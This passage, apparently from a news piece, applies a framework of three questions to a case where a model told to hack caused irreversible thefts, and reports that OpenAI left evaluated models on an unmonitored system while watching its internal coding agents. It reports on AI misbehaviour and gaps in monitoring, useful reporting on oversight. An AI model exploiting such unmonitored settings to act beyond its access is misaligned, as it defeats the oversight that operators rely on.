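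Finlay's three questions fit the case best. The stakes are high when a model is told to hack, its thefts can't be undone, and whoever runs the test must above all limit its access. Under her scheme, such a model would have been monitored as closely as possible. OpenAI did roughly the reverse, according to the employee who spoke to Booth. It carefully monitored its internal coding agents but ran models under evaluation on a separate system that nobody monitored by default. In August OpenAI promised to use much more computing power to watch for misbehaviour.
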